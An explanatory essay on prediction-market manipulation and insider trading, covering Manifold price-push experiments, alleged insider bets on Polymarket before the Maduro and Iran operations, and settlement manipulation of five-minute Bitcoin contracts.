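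A limit also reduces the reward for research, since nobody would commission a private YouGov poll to win an $850 bet. And the limit protects the price from rich bettors only if the exchange can identify its customers. On an exchange that accepts pseudonyms, a bettor like Théo, who reportedly used 11 accounts even though there was no limit to evade, could get around a limit by opening more.

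## Random trades on Manifold: how long a false price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how quickly other traders correct a price that one person has moved. They randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold, an exchange that uses a play currency called mana, to three groups. In the first group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought No until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days, when more than half of the effect remained.

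Manifold had about 10,000 active users when the experiment began in December 2023, and anyone could create a market. Users traded with play money called mana, which cost $1 per 100. They could convert it only into donations to charity, though many also cared about their place on the leaderboard. Manifold's prices were nevertheless well calibrated.

### How Manifold sets a price

Manifold's market maker is a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares and trades with anyone. If the pool contains y Yes shares and n No shares, the price of Yes is n/(n + y). When someone spends x mana on Yes, the program converts the money into x Yes shares and x No shares and adds them to the pool. It then gives the buyer q Yes shares, just enough to bring the product of the two totals back to its old value:

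(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn.

This is called constant-product pricing. Manifold uses a slightly more general formula so that markets can open at any price, but the two formulas are identical for a market that opens at 50 percent.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares, so the price is 50 percent. A trader who spends 105.5 mana on Yes receives 201 shares. The pool now has 904.5 Yes shares and 1,105.5 No shares, and the price is 55 percent. If the true chance is 50 percent, the trader's shares are worth 100.5 mana on average. Moving the price by 5 points therefore has an expected cost of 5 mana, or five cents at the time.

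Correcting the price is worth just as little. A trader who knows that 50 percent is right can spend 95.5 mana on 201 No shares, which returns the price to 50 percent and earns 5 mana on average. About three-quarters of that profit comes from moving the price from 55 to 52.5 percent. Moving it the rest of the way takes another 49 mana, earns little more than 1 mana, and may tie up the money until the market settles, so even a well-informed trader has a reason to stop partway.

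### How much of the push remained

Rasooly and Rozzi pushed each market's price up or down by 5 points, so the two groups started 10 points apart, after adjusting for their original prices.

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

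Prices vary more as time passes, so the last figure is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points. Leaving out the 46 markets that had already settled raises the estimate slightly, to 5.9 points.

Like the bias in Kalshi's single-name markets, errors of this size barely change the average Brier score, but they matter more to someone relying on a single price. Rasooly and Rozzi think a determined manipulator could have a larger effect than they did, because they traded only once in each market and always moved the price by the same amount.

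The push faded faster in busier markets. Where someone had traded in the previous 24 hours, 51 percent of it had gone after a week, compared with 19 percent elsewhere. The push shrank by 33 percent in markets with more traders and 17 percent in those with fewer, and by 31 percent in markets with higher total volume and 19 percent in those with lower. Prices also recovered faster when the same question appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without trading (47 percent against 23). Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37 percent of the push had gone after a week.

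The markets were all small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. The results therefore apply to little-watched prices that a dollar or two can move, and much less to a presidential contract on Polymarket.

Play money doesn't seem to explain why false prices last. In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, less a 5 percent fee. Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, spending $15.72 on average and never more than $175. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, so 42 percent of the push had reversed. Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among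 markets with recent trading, results were similar in the two currencies.

### Why other traders leave the error alone

Hanson and Oprea expect a manipulated price to attract informed traders, but traders on Manifold could earn only a few cents by correcting one. They also didn't know in advance that the experimenters would be trading, so they had no reason to prepare. The experiment therefore can't show whether expecting manipulators leads people to do more research. It does show that an error can last for months when traders earn very little by correcting it.

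False prices last partly because traders can't correct a price without looking at it. Manifold has many automated traders that search for mispriced contracts, but they need something to compare the price with. That may be why prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus.

Traders who do notice a change may think it reflects new information. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market in which 11 traders, each with 100 units of money, hold beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. An outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55 percent. If the traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs, about 40 percent of the increase eventually disappears. They are averse to risk and have limited money, so they don't bet enough to remove the rest. With 61 such traders, 82 percent disappears. But if the original 11 give the price 80 percent of the weight in their beliefs, only 16 percent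 disappears, and if they adopt the price as their belief, none does.

The simulation by Smart and colleagues shows what happens when the manipulator stays in the market. It has 100 ordinary traders and one large trader whose mistaken valuation never changes. At each step, an ordinary trader's valuation becomes

(1 − h)[(1 − s)M + sV] + hm,

where V is the trader's previous valuation, M is a new private signal about the truth and m is the market price. The number s measures stubbornness, and h measures how much the trader copies the price. Everyone then bets in proportion to their money and to the gap between their valuation and the price.

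Without copying, the price settles where the bets on each side balance. The error in the price equals the large trader's error multiplied by that trader's share of all the money. If a trader with 30 percent of the money values a contract worth 50 cents at 70 cents, the price will be 56 cents. In the simulations, the large trader needed about 40 percent of the money to make a meaningful difference.

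Other traders do less to correct a false price when they partly copy it. Suppose their valuations are always halfway between the true value, 50 cents, and the current price. When the price reaches 56 cents, they value the contract at 53 cents instead of 50, so they sell less and the price rises further, until the bets balance at about 59 cents. If they copied the price completely, it would rise to 70 cents.

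In the simulated markets, moderate copying barely slowed the recovery from a shock, while complete copying slowed it and made the price swing back and forth. But the simulated traders received a fresh and fairly accurate signal at every step. An obscure Manifold question may get no news for weeks, and the last price may be the best evidence anyone has.

### Why earlier tests found faster reversals

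Earlier experimenters had found that prices recovered within minutes or hours. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses and cancelled them before the race. He compared each horse with a control that had similar odds and that he did not bet on. The bets visibly moved the odds but had almost no net effect on how other people bet. In an earlier version of the paper, Camerer (1996) took this to mean that bettors hadn't mistaken the bets for information, but in the published version he concluded that some had and others hadn't.

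Cancelling the bets explains much of the difference from Manifold. Racetrack odds depend on the total money bet on each horse, so withdrawing a bet undoes its direct effect, and the odds could stay distorted only if other people had copied the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi left their trades in place, so each price would stay wrong until somebody else traded.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006) pointed out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that an early bet at a racetrack is also a weak sign of inside knowledge. The payout depends on the final odds, so an insider would rather bet at the last moment, when others have no time to follow. On a prediction market, traders lock in their price when they buy, which gives insiders a reason to act early and makes a sudden large purchase a more believable sign of inside knowledge.

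Rhode and Strumpf ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential election. They made 11 sets of trades worth $3,116 in total, about 2 percent of all trading, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to decide which party to buy. They traded in the evening, when few people were watching. On average, prices rose by about 4 percent of their value in the first half hour, lost half of that gain within two hours and were back to normal within twelve.

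These markets had about a thousand active traders, all following the same election. They could compare two kinds of contract, one on which candidate would win the most votes and another on each candidate's share of the vote. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one, prices in the other hardly moved, which suggests people didn't think the trades reflected news. When they traded in both at once, the effect on prices lasted about a day, although the estimates are imprecise. The second contract seems to have helped traders spot a false price, much as Metaculus may have done on Manifold.

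Sample size matters too. Rasooly and Rozzi had hundreds of separate markets, while an average over 11 sets of trades in two linked markets can easily miss a small lasting effect. The earlier tests are good evidence that a closely watched price quickly recovers most of the way, but they can't show that it recovers completely.

A false price may also last longer when the push is small. On October 15, 2004, a single trader on TradeSports drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes, and the price recovered within minutes. A fall of 44 points with no news to explain it looks like a mistake or an attack. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their 5-point pushes lasted because the resulting prices were still plausible.

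### When a false price reaches readers

A false price can get into the news even if it lasts only a short time. The 2004 trader put about $20,000 into the attack, and Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the trader would have lost a little over 10 percent of that by buying the contracts back immediately. The attack got wide press coverage at a time when a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal cost $200,000, though some of the coverage told readers that one trader had caused the fall.

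Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, studied how often journalists quote prices that have just moved. They searched 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 and matched 918 sentences to the market whose odds each one quoted. They found 44,976 price moves of at least 5 points that came with a burst of buying or selling in one direction. In the three days after such a move, articles quoted the market's odds about a third more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. This doesn't show that the moves caused the coverage, because the same event can move a price and give reporters something to write about.

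A market's earlier trading volume was a much better predictor of whether the press would quote its odds than the size of the price move. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move typically came with $5,171 of one-sided trading, and journalists quoted the odds within a week after 0.55 percent of moves. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were $56,927 and 6.93 percent. Dividing the money by the rate gives about $940,000 per quoted move in the obscure markets and $820,000 in the prominent ones, so someone who wants publicity would not save money by choosing an obscure market, even though each move there is cheaper. The amount per quoted move varied more by topic, ranging from $293,000 for culture to $5.58 million for sports, with politics at $455,000.

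These figures don't measure the cost of planting a number in the news. Many of the moves probably followed real events, and reporters may be less likely to quote a price that has moved for no apparent reason, which would make publicity more expensive. But a manipulator doesn't lose all the money, because the contracts still have value. If the price rises steadily as the money goes in, someone who pushes a fairly priced 50-cent contract to 55 cents pays 52.5 cents on average and expects to lose about 5 percent of the stake, as in the Manifold example. At the observed rate, getting one quotation from the prominent markets would take about 14 pushes, with an expected loss of around $40,000 before fees. A political campaign could afford that, though any single bet could lose far more. Publicity may also have become cheaper since the study period, because Dow Jones, CNN, CNBC and Fox have made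 deals to use Polymarket's or Kalshi's prices.

In the summer of 2024, the effect of a much smaller purchase on Manifold reached readers. Traders bet on whether Kamala Harris would win the presidency with each possible running mate. Manifold would cancel the bets on anyone Harris didn't choose and return the money, less fees. Nobody could therefore profit from correcting the price of someone who wasn't going to be chosen, however wrong it was. The commentator Matt Yglesias nevertheless used the market to argue that Harris should court Republicans who opposed Trump, though he warned readers not to take the numbers literally.

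One user thought a price of 38 percent was too low for Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, and spent 140 mana to raise it to 44 percent, Harris's overall chance of winning. By then 140 mana cost less than 20 cents, and the user expected to get nearly all of it back. While that purchase was still holding up the price, Manifold's politics newsletter cited the market in four paragraphs presenting Whitmer as a reasonable choice. The newsletter's writer later admitted that citing the market had been sloppy, but said the passage might have appeared anyway because the price matched what the writer already believed.

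## Bets before the Maduro and Iran operations: what insiders add to a forecast

A market price can stay wrong even while insiders are trading. For nearly all of the evening of January 2, 2026, Polymarket's price implied less than a 13 percent chance that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of the month. US forces captured him a few hours later. Prosecutors say a soldier who had helped plan the raid was among those buying Yes that evening. Eight weeks later, six new accounts bet on a US strike on Iran shortly before it happened. If insiders improve forecasts as much as Hanson hopes, the improvement should be visible in markets like these.

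### The Maduro contract

Polymarket listed the contract on December 11, 2025. Three days earlier, Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, had signed a nondisclosure agreement covering operations in the region. The most detailed account of what he allegedly did next is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's civil lawsuit, *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief, and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026). On December 24 he applied for an account at a regulated US exchange, but he couldn't open it despite contacting customer support on three consecutive days. On December 26 he opened a Polymarket account instead and moved about $35,000 from his bank to a cryptocurrency exchange.

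| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Price of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| December 30, evening | Van Dyke buys about 14,600 contracts | Below 13 cents |
| January 1, evening | Buys 73,700 | Below 13 cents |
| January 2, morning | Buys about 90,300 | Below 13 cents |
| January 2, 8:30–10 p.m. | Buys more than 250,000 | Below 13 cents |
| January 2, 10:42 p.m. | Brief spike | About 22 cents |
| January 3, 1:15 a.m. | | Still below 13 cents |
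| January 3, 4:21 a.m. | President Trump announces the capture | 37.5 cents |
| January 3, 4:25 a.m. | | 95.5 cents |

Van Dyke bought about 436,000 contracts at an average of 7.4 cents each, or $32,538 in total, and made more than $404,000 when the contracts paid out. Whoever held the other side lost that amount.

He also bought Yes in three related contracts, including one on whether the US would invade Venezuela by the end of January. He sold that position at a profit on the day of the raid, but the contract later settled as No. A trader can know about a raid without knowing how a contract's rules will treat it, and anyone who had copied this purchase and held on would have lost money.

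Nechepurenko, using data from Gomez-Cram and colleagues, describes two other accounts that look suspicious. One dates from 4:44 p.m. Eastern time on January 2 and made about $75,000 on less than $6,000 of trading. The other dates from 10:42 p.m. and made about $142,000 on $25,000 of trading. The price spiked to 22 cents at about the same time, so this account may have caused the spike. If so, the buyer was right, but other traders undid the move within moments, as they should when a manipulator moves the price.

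The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* puts Van Dyke's total profit from about 13 bets at $409,881. It alleges that on January 6, after the press had noticed the trades, he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email. Polymarket says it flagged his trading to the authorities. The CFTC brought its first insider-trading charges over event contracts when he was arrested in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

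Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection for his criminal trial began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026 (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026). Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the case but left open for trial whether the bets were "swaps", a type of contract that federal insider-trading law covers. The answer could decide three of the five charges. Prosecutors say the bets qualify because Maduro's removal could have economic consequences. The CFTC gives the prices of oil, Venezuelan bonds and the Venezuelan currency as examples of what it could affect.

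The defence says the bets were ordinary. Without conceding that Van Dyke made them, his lawyers have also suggested that he could have relied on public information, which would make him a trader who had done good research, not an insider. But if the public evidence was so strong, it is hard to see why other people were selling Yes at 7 cents.

### The strike on Iran

The US and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026. The law professors Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million from a contract on whether the US would strike by that day. They bought Yes shares for as little as 10 cents each. One of the accounts, "Magamyman", first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17 percent chance of a strike.

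Quartz's *A Polymarket bet placed shortly before news of U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that the account Magamyman bet $87,000, and Mitts and Ofir put its profit at about $553,000. At 17 cents a contract, $87,000 would have made a profit of only about $425,000. The larger profit implies an average price below 14 cents. The account's buying therefore doesn't seem to have raised the price much, unless some of the money went into cheaper contracts.

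The evidence that these traders were insiders is weaker than in the Maduro case. People traded more than $529 million on the timing of US strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so some new accounts were bound to win large sums by luck. Sethi also points out in *Trading on Violence* that one person may have owned all six accounts, in which case their wins would be one suspicious coincidence rather than six. Still, some people do seem to bet using military secrets. Israeli authorities have indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information on Polymarket.

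### What the forecast gained

Van Dyke stopped buying Maduro contracts more than six hours before the announcement, when the price was still below 13 cents. For an event that happened, moving a forecast from 7.4 to 13 percent improves its Brier score by 0.10, from 0.86 to 0.76. The actual improvement was probably smaller because 13 cents is an upper limit on the price. The Bezos tip on Kalshi improved the score by 0.40, days in advance.

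The price rose faster in the last three hours, from less than 13 cents to 37.5 cents. More insiders may have been buying, or word of the raid may have been getting out. When the US president announced Maduro's capture, the price still implied that Maduro was more likely than not to stay in power through the month.

The price moved so little partly because Van Dyke, unlike the informed trader in Kyle's model, had a limited budget of about $35,000. Plenty of traders were also willing to sell to him, and they had good reasons. A contract with a deadline loses value every day that nothing happens, and an earlier contract on Maduro leaving during 2025 had just expired worthless.

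Insiders also have reasons to bet late. Military plans change, so a bet placed three weeks ahead could lose even if the information behind it was correct at the time. A late bet also ties up money for less time and gives others less chance to notice it. Forecasters are likely to get less warning from an insider's trade the more its profit depends on an exact date.

An airline or an embassy could have used several days' notice of either operation. A price that drifted up by a few cents overnight, or a 17 percent chance a little over an hour before the news from Iran, would have been much less useful. Hanson's own test of information is whether it improves decisions, and by that test these insiders supplied very little of value, even though they made a lot of money.

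### Measuring the leak

*ForesightFlow* proposes a number for how much of the news reached the price early:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final payout − opening price).

A score of 0.6 means that the price had moved 60 percent of the way from its opening level to its final value before the news was public. Nobody has published scores for the Maduro contracts, but a rough estimate can start from Van Dyke's average price of 7.4 cents instead of the opening price. By that measure, the price of Yes had moved at most 6 percent of the way to $1 by 1:15 a.m., and about a third of the way by the announcement.

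Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, tried to score 18 markets on the conflict with Iran. Only one, a later contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, had everything the method needs, including a known time for the event, an opening date before it and a full price history. The contract opened at 25 cents and stood at 33.5 cents just before news of an American operation inside the country on April 3. It eventually paid $1, so 8.5 cents of the 75-cent rise came before the news, which gives a score of 0.11.

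That 11 percent is poor evidence of insider trading. The price had been as high as 46 cents in March and was falling during the final day before the operation, with no last-minute jump. Afterwards, traders decided that the operation, a rescue mission, didn't count as US forces entering Iran, and the price of Yes fell to almost nothing. Polymarket's settlement process then ruled that the mission did count. Someone who had known about the mission in advance could have bought Yes and seen it lose nearly all its value within days.

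The score also depends heavily on when the news is assumed to have broken. If the calculation ends one hour before settlement instead of just before the event, the same contract scores −0.33. In a pilot study of 725 markets, *ForesightFlow* found that scores calculated this cruder way did not distinguish markets settled by an event from a comparison group. Even a well-timed score can't separate trading on secrets from good analysis of public information, because both raise the price before the news.

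### Searching for insiders across Polymarket

Mitts and Ofir looked for suspicious trading in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They examined each account's bets in each market separately, since someone may have inside knowledge of one event and none of the next. Their score combines five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same account's other bets
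- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event it came
- how consistently the account bet on one side

The screen flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9 percent of the time, far more often than in random reshufflings of the data. Mitts and Ofir estimate that these bets made about $143 million in abnormal profit. That averages about $680 per pair, so the typical flagged bet made far less than Van Dyke's.

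The win rate is weaker evidence of inside information than it seems. Someone who buys fairly priced contracts at 70 cents will also win 70 percent of the time. Because profitability is one of the five signals, the screen favours winners whether or not they knew anything. Comparing them with random data corrects for this only if the random data go through the same selection.

Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen ignores sales, leaves out positions below $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. But the total must also include some people who were lucky or had done their research, which inflates it. They acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence, and that a winning bet may have been half of a hedge whose other half lost. The total is best read as a measure of unusual trading, an unknown part of which came from insiders.

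Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a narrower screen to find people who open an account for a single bet. It flags accounts that opened within a week of an event, traded only on that event, stopped afterwards, and had at least $1,000 in trading volume and at least $1,000 in profit. Nechepurenko reports that 1,950 accounts met these conditions, with a median profit of $2,758. Some may belong to newcomers who joined during a big news story and got lucky, or to experienced traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy.

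The net buying of these accounts predicted both the next price change and the outcome. The link to the outcome is partly circular, because an account had to win to be on the list. Heavier trading by these accounts did not significantly reduce the error in prices, which matters more for Hanson's argument. They bet in the right direction, as the soldier allegedly did, but did not move the price enough to make a measurable difference. The test could have missed a small improvement.

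### Could insiders make prices worse?

The Maduro and Iran prices suggest that insiders may add little to a forecast. Insiders could also make it less accurate, as the finance professors Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty argued about stock prices in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices* (1992). An insider who takes part of the profit can discourage other people from paying for research. The insider then faces much less competition, and so holds back on trading to avoid moving the price.

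The one-round version of Kyle's model illustrates this. As before, the contract's value has a standard deviation of $0.20, and noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Suppose research costs $43 and reveals nine-tenths of the variance in the contract's value. Without an insider, two researchers take part and make about $45 each before costs. Because they compete, they trade more in total than one would alone, and the price reflects two-thirds of what they know, leaving a variance of 0.016 in the contract's value given the price.

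If an insider who knows the exact value joins the market, both researchers leave, because even one researcher competing with the insider would make only about $42, less than the research costs. The insider then trades alone and reveals half of the variance, leaving 0.020 unrevealed. The average Brier score worsens from 0.226 to 0.230 despite the insider's knowledge.

The result is sensitive to the cost of research, however. If the research cost $40, one researcher would stay and compete with the insider, and the price would be more accurate than before the insider arrived. If it cost $50, only one researcher would have taken part without the insider, and replacing that researcher with a better-informed insider would also make the price more accurate. Insiders reduce accuracy in this example only when they drive out several competing researchers who together would have revealed more.

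That could happen with a company's earnings, which outside analysts can estimate quite well. It is less likely with the date of a secret raid, because no amount of research would reveal it. The chance of an insider trading also has to be high enough to worry researchers. If one contract in a hundred attracts a well-funded insider, most research will still be profitable.

Timing makes the argument stronger for prediction markets than the one-round example suggests. For weeks before the raid, an analyst could have studied troop movements and diplomacy and helped keep the price sensible. If that analyst thought Maduro had a 5 percent chance of falling and sold Yes at 7 cents, the bet would have been reasonable on the public evidence but would have lost 93 cents a contract. If such losses drive analysts away, the market becomes less accurate during the weeks when people could act on the forecast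 and slightly more accurate in the last few hours, when they mostly can't.

Nobody has shown that this has happened on Polymarket. Headlines about the Maduro bets did not scare off bettors in general, who traded hundreds of millions of dollars on Iran less than two months later. But that volume could have come from noise traders, whose money would attract analysts back. As on Kalshi, markets can keep running despite insiders as long as enough other people are willing to lose money.

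### Warnings, secrets and violence

People outside the market have more at stake than the bettors. A bet on a raid could warn the target and get soldiers killed. There is no sign this happened in Venezuela, where the raid succeeded, and the Justice Department says reports of unusual trading appeared only after the announcement. But Polymarket publishes every trade, so a foreign intelligence service could look for new accounts making large bets on one side, without waiting for the price to move.

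Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called trading on inside information "sort of an inevitability" and said that it has many benefits. In wartime, the most appealing benefit would be warning civilians. People in Tehran might have wanted to know that a strike was coming, whatever the American and Israeli governments preferred. Hanson's comparison with the press supports this view.

A weak warning is much more useful to a military target than to the public. A president's bodyguards can move him to another house for the night after a suspicious bet and lose very little if they are wrong, but a family can't leave the city every time the chance of a strike rises from 10 to 17 percent. The warning would have to be much stronger or earlier to help civilians, and by then it would have reached the target too. Governments could also place false bets to mislead their enemies, spending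 no more than the soldier allegedly did, and those bets would also mislead civilians.

Other leaks put less at risk. Mitts and Ofir describe an account that made more than $1 million by predicting Google's annual list of top searches, and another that bought heavily in the days before Taylor Swift announced her engagement. Leaks like these harm an employer who can't keep a product secret or a friend whose confidence someone has betrayed for money. These harms are modest, but the public gains almost nothing from learning either fact a few days early. This doesn't settle whether the law should treat such leaks like leaks of military secrets.

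Sethi worries more about what these markets might encourage people to do. Polymarket doesn't know who its traders are, so insider trading is easier to notice than to prevent. (If the CFTC is right, Van Dyke first tried an exchange that checks identities, so anonymity may not have been what attracted him.) The same anonymity could let someone who plans an attack profit from the attack. Sethi quotes Sean Guillory and Dan Zimmermann, who argue that almost any market on whether a leader stays in power is technically an assassination market, because killing the leader makes one side win.

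Kalshi tried to avoid this problem in its contract on whether Khamenei would leave office. When he died, it paid traders the last price before his death instead of $1. Sethi doesn't think this is enough. Suppose an attacker buys Yes at 20 cents and the price reaches 40 before the killing. The attacker makes 20 cents a contract instead of 80, which is still a return of 100 percent. The rule limits the attacker's profit most when the price doesn't respond to what the attacker knows, but then the market gives no warning.

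## Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract: moving the result itself

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket began opening a new Bitcoin contract every five minutes, day and night. An Up contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at or above its starting price, called the strike. A Down contract pays $1 if the price ends lower. A trader holding Up contracts can win without knowing where the price is heading, by buying enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push it over the strike.

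In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai and Ruizhe Jia of Stanford and Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University looked for traders who moved the settlement price to win their bets. They concluded that 821 accounts made $8.2 million this way in two months, mostly at the expense of casual traders. Hanson and Oprea's model doesn't cover this case, because these traders change the result they are betting on.

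### What a push is worth

Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines Bitcoin prices from many exchanges. A big order on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, moves this combined price because traders who exploit price differences between exchanges keep their prices close together. Bitcoin's price typically moved only 0.066 percent in five minutes, or about $46 if Bitcoin costs $70,000. The price therefore often ends close enough to the strike for one large order to decide the result.

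Suppose a trader holds 50,000 Up contracts, and Up has a 41 percent chance of winning with ten seconds left. In Dai and colleagues' data, this is how often the slight underdog won an ordinary near-even contract. When a burst of Bitcoin trading backed the underdog, it won 65 percent of the time. If a push has the same effect, it is worth

50,000 × (0.65 − 0.41) × $1 = $12,000.

The push might require buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin, the average size of the bursts in the study. The trader can sell the Bitcoin afterwards, so the push costs only the fees plus the difference between the inflated price they paid and the price they get back. On average, the trader gains $8,600 if that cost is 0.2 percent of the purchase, or $3,400, and loses $5,000 if it is 1 percent.

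A position of 50,000 contracts would be unusually large, since only about 105,000 contracts changed hands in a typical five-minute period. When the burst was upward, the 821 accounts together held an average of about 8,800 more Up than Down contracts at the close. The same push would add about $2,100 to that position's value, so the round trip would have to cost less than about 0.12 percent for the manipulator to profit. Manipulation on this scale is profitable only for people who can trade Bitcoin very cheaply, or at times when a smaller order is enough. The biggest bursts relative to the level of trading were more common at weekends, which accounted for 44 percent of the periods with such bursts and 27 percent of other periods. They were also more common overnight, when fewer people trade.

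### How the push hides among other orders

Dai and colleagues built a model to work out who pays for the manipulation. First, someone trades a contract on the prediction market, usually an ordinary trader but sometimes a manipulator, and nobody can tell which. Next, an order arrives in the Bitcoin market, either from an informed trader or from someone trading at random. Finally, just before settlement, another Bitcoin order arrives, from the manipulator if there is one and otherwise from another ordinary Bitcoin trader. Market makers see every order, including the one for the contract, and set prices as in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

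In the paper's example, Bitcoin's true value is either $1 above or $1 below the strike, and 30 percent of ordinary orders come from traders who know which. The contract settles on the final Bitcoin price plus a random error of up to 10 cents either way, because the official price also depends on exchanges that the manipulator doesn't control.

Suppose the manipulator has bought an Up contract. If the first Bitcoin order is a purchase, the price rises to 30 cents above the strike and the contract will win anyway, so the manipulator does nothing. If the first order is a sale, the price falls to 30 cents below the strike and the manipulator buys Bitcoin.

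Without manipulators, a late Bitcoin purchase would cancel out the earlier sale and return the price to the strike, where the contract would have a 50 percent chance of paying out. But Bitcoin market makers have seen somebody buy an Up contract, so they suspect that a late purchase is an attempt to push the price up, and they raise the price less. In the example, the manipulator makes only about 4 percent of contract purchases, but that is enough to leave the price 2.6 cents below the strike after a late purchase, where the contract has a 37 percent chance.

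Pushing is still profitable, earning the manipulator about 5 cents per contract. The manipulator buys the contract for 50 cents, wins 69 percent of the time, and spends an average of 14 cents on pushing. Entering more often would arouse more suspicion and weaken each push, so manipulators benefit from holding back.

Ordinary buyers pay the same 50 cents but can't push the price. After an early sale, they need someone else to buy Bitcoin, and that purchase now moves the price less than it used to. Suspicion of pushing lowers their overall chance of winning from 50 to 47 percent, an average loss of 3 cents per contract, even though nobody is pushing when they hold it.

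The model's formulas imply that 73 percent of ordinary buyers' losses in the example go to market makers on the prediction market, who sell for 50 cents a contract worth 48 cents on average. Another 20 percent pays for the pushes, and 7 percent is the manipulator's profit. Down contracts are overpriced in the same way, and competition can't lower both prices to 48 cents because anybody could then buy one of each for 96 cents and collect $1.

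Bitcoin becomes easier to trade, because market makers worry less that a late buyer knows something and so offer a better price. But the price also becomes less informative. The manipulator sometimes takes the place of an informed trader, and because market makers are less wary, a real informed trader's purchase moves the price less. The loss is small in this example, where the final price accounts for 16.0 percent of the variance in Bitcoin's value instead of 16.5 percent.

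### Bursts of trading on Binance

After Polymarket launched the five-minute contract, the gap between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period grew by about 50 percent, compared with the rest of the period and with the months before Polymarket had such contracts. Price movements in those ten seconds grew by 15 percent.

The timing could be a coincidence, so which contracts attracted the trading matters more. Dai and colleagues called a contract near-even if Up was trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, as about 6 percent were. The late increase in trading was 3.9 times as large for these contracts as for the rest. About a quarter of the final price move also reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth for other contracts, whereas a move caused by genuine news should have lasted. As the model predicts, Binance traders posted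 about 19 percent more offers near the current price just before near-even contracts settled. Polymarket's market makers withdrew 64 percent of theirs, presumably to avoid losing money to someone pushing the price.

To see whether pushes work, the researchers compared each period's last ten seconds with a typical ten seconds earlier in the same period. They flagged the tenth of periods with the highest ratios, 1,613 in all, in which the gap between buying and selling was at least 16 times its usual size. The underdog did far better when one of these bursts backed it:

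| Price of the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog won, ordinary periods | Underdog won, burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

Favourites trading at 90 cents or more almost never lost in ordinary periods, but they lost a third of the time when a burst went against them. In those cases, a 95 percent forecast would have had an average Brier score of about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent.

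The table shows that late bursts can decide the result, but it doesn't show why people placed the orders. A purchase of this size raises the price whatever the buyer's motive. Among contracts with a favourite at 90 cents or more, 300 bursts backed the favourite and 304 opposed it. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that manipulators often try to overturn near-certain results. But manipulators gain little by helping a side that is already winning, so we would also expect an even split if many bursts had nothing to do with Polymarket. The best evidence of intent is that a third of near-even contracts had a burst, compared with 9 percent of the others.

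### Who gained and who paid

Polymarket's public records don't show who traded on Binance, so Dai and colleagues labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged periods and made at least $2,000 in total from them. They used trading patterns to identify market makers among the remaining accounts. The last group, about 242,000 accounts, was mostly casual traders.

| Group | Flagged periods | Other periods |
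|---|---|---|
| 821 "manipulators" | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The casual group lost $4,715 per flagged period and $221 per ordinary one. The manipulators seem to depend on the bursts for their gains, since they roughly broke even the rest of the time.

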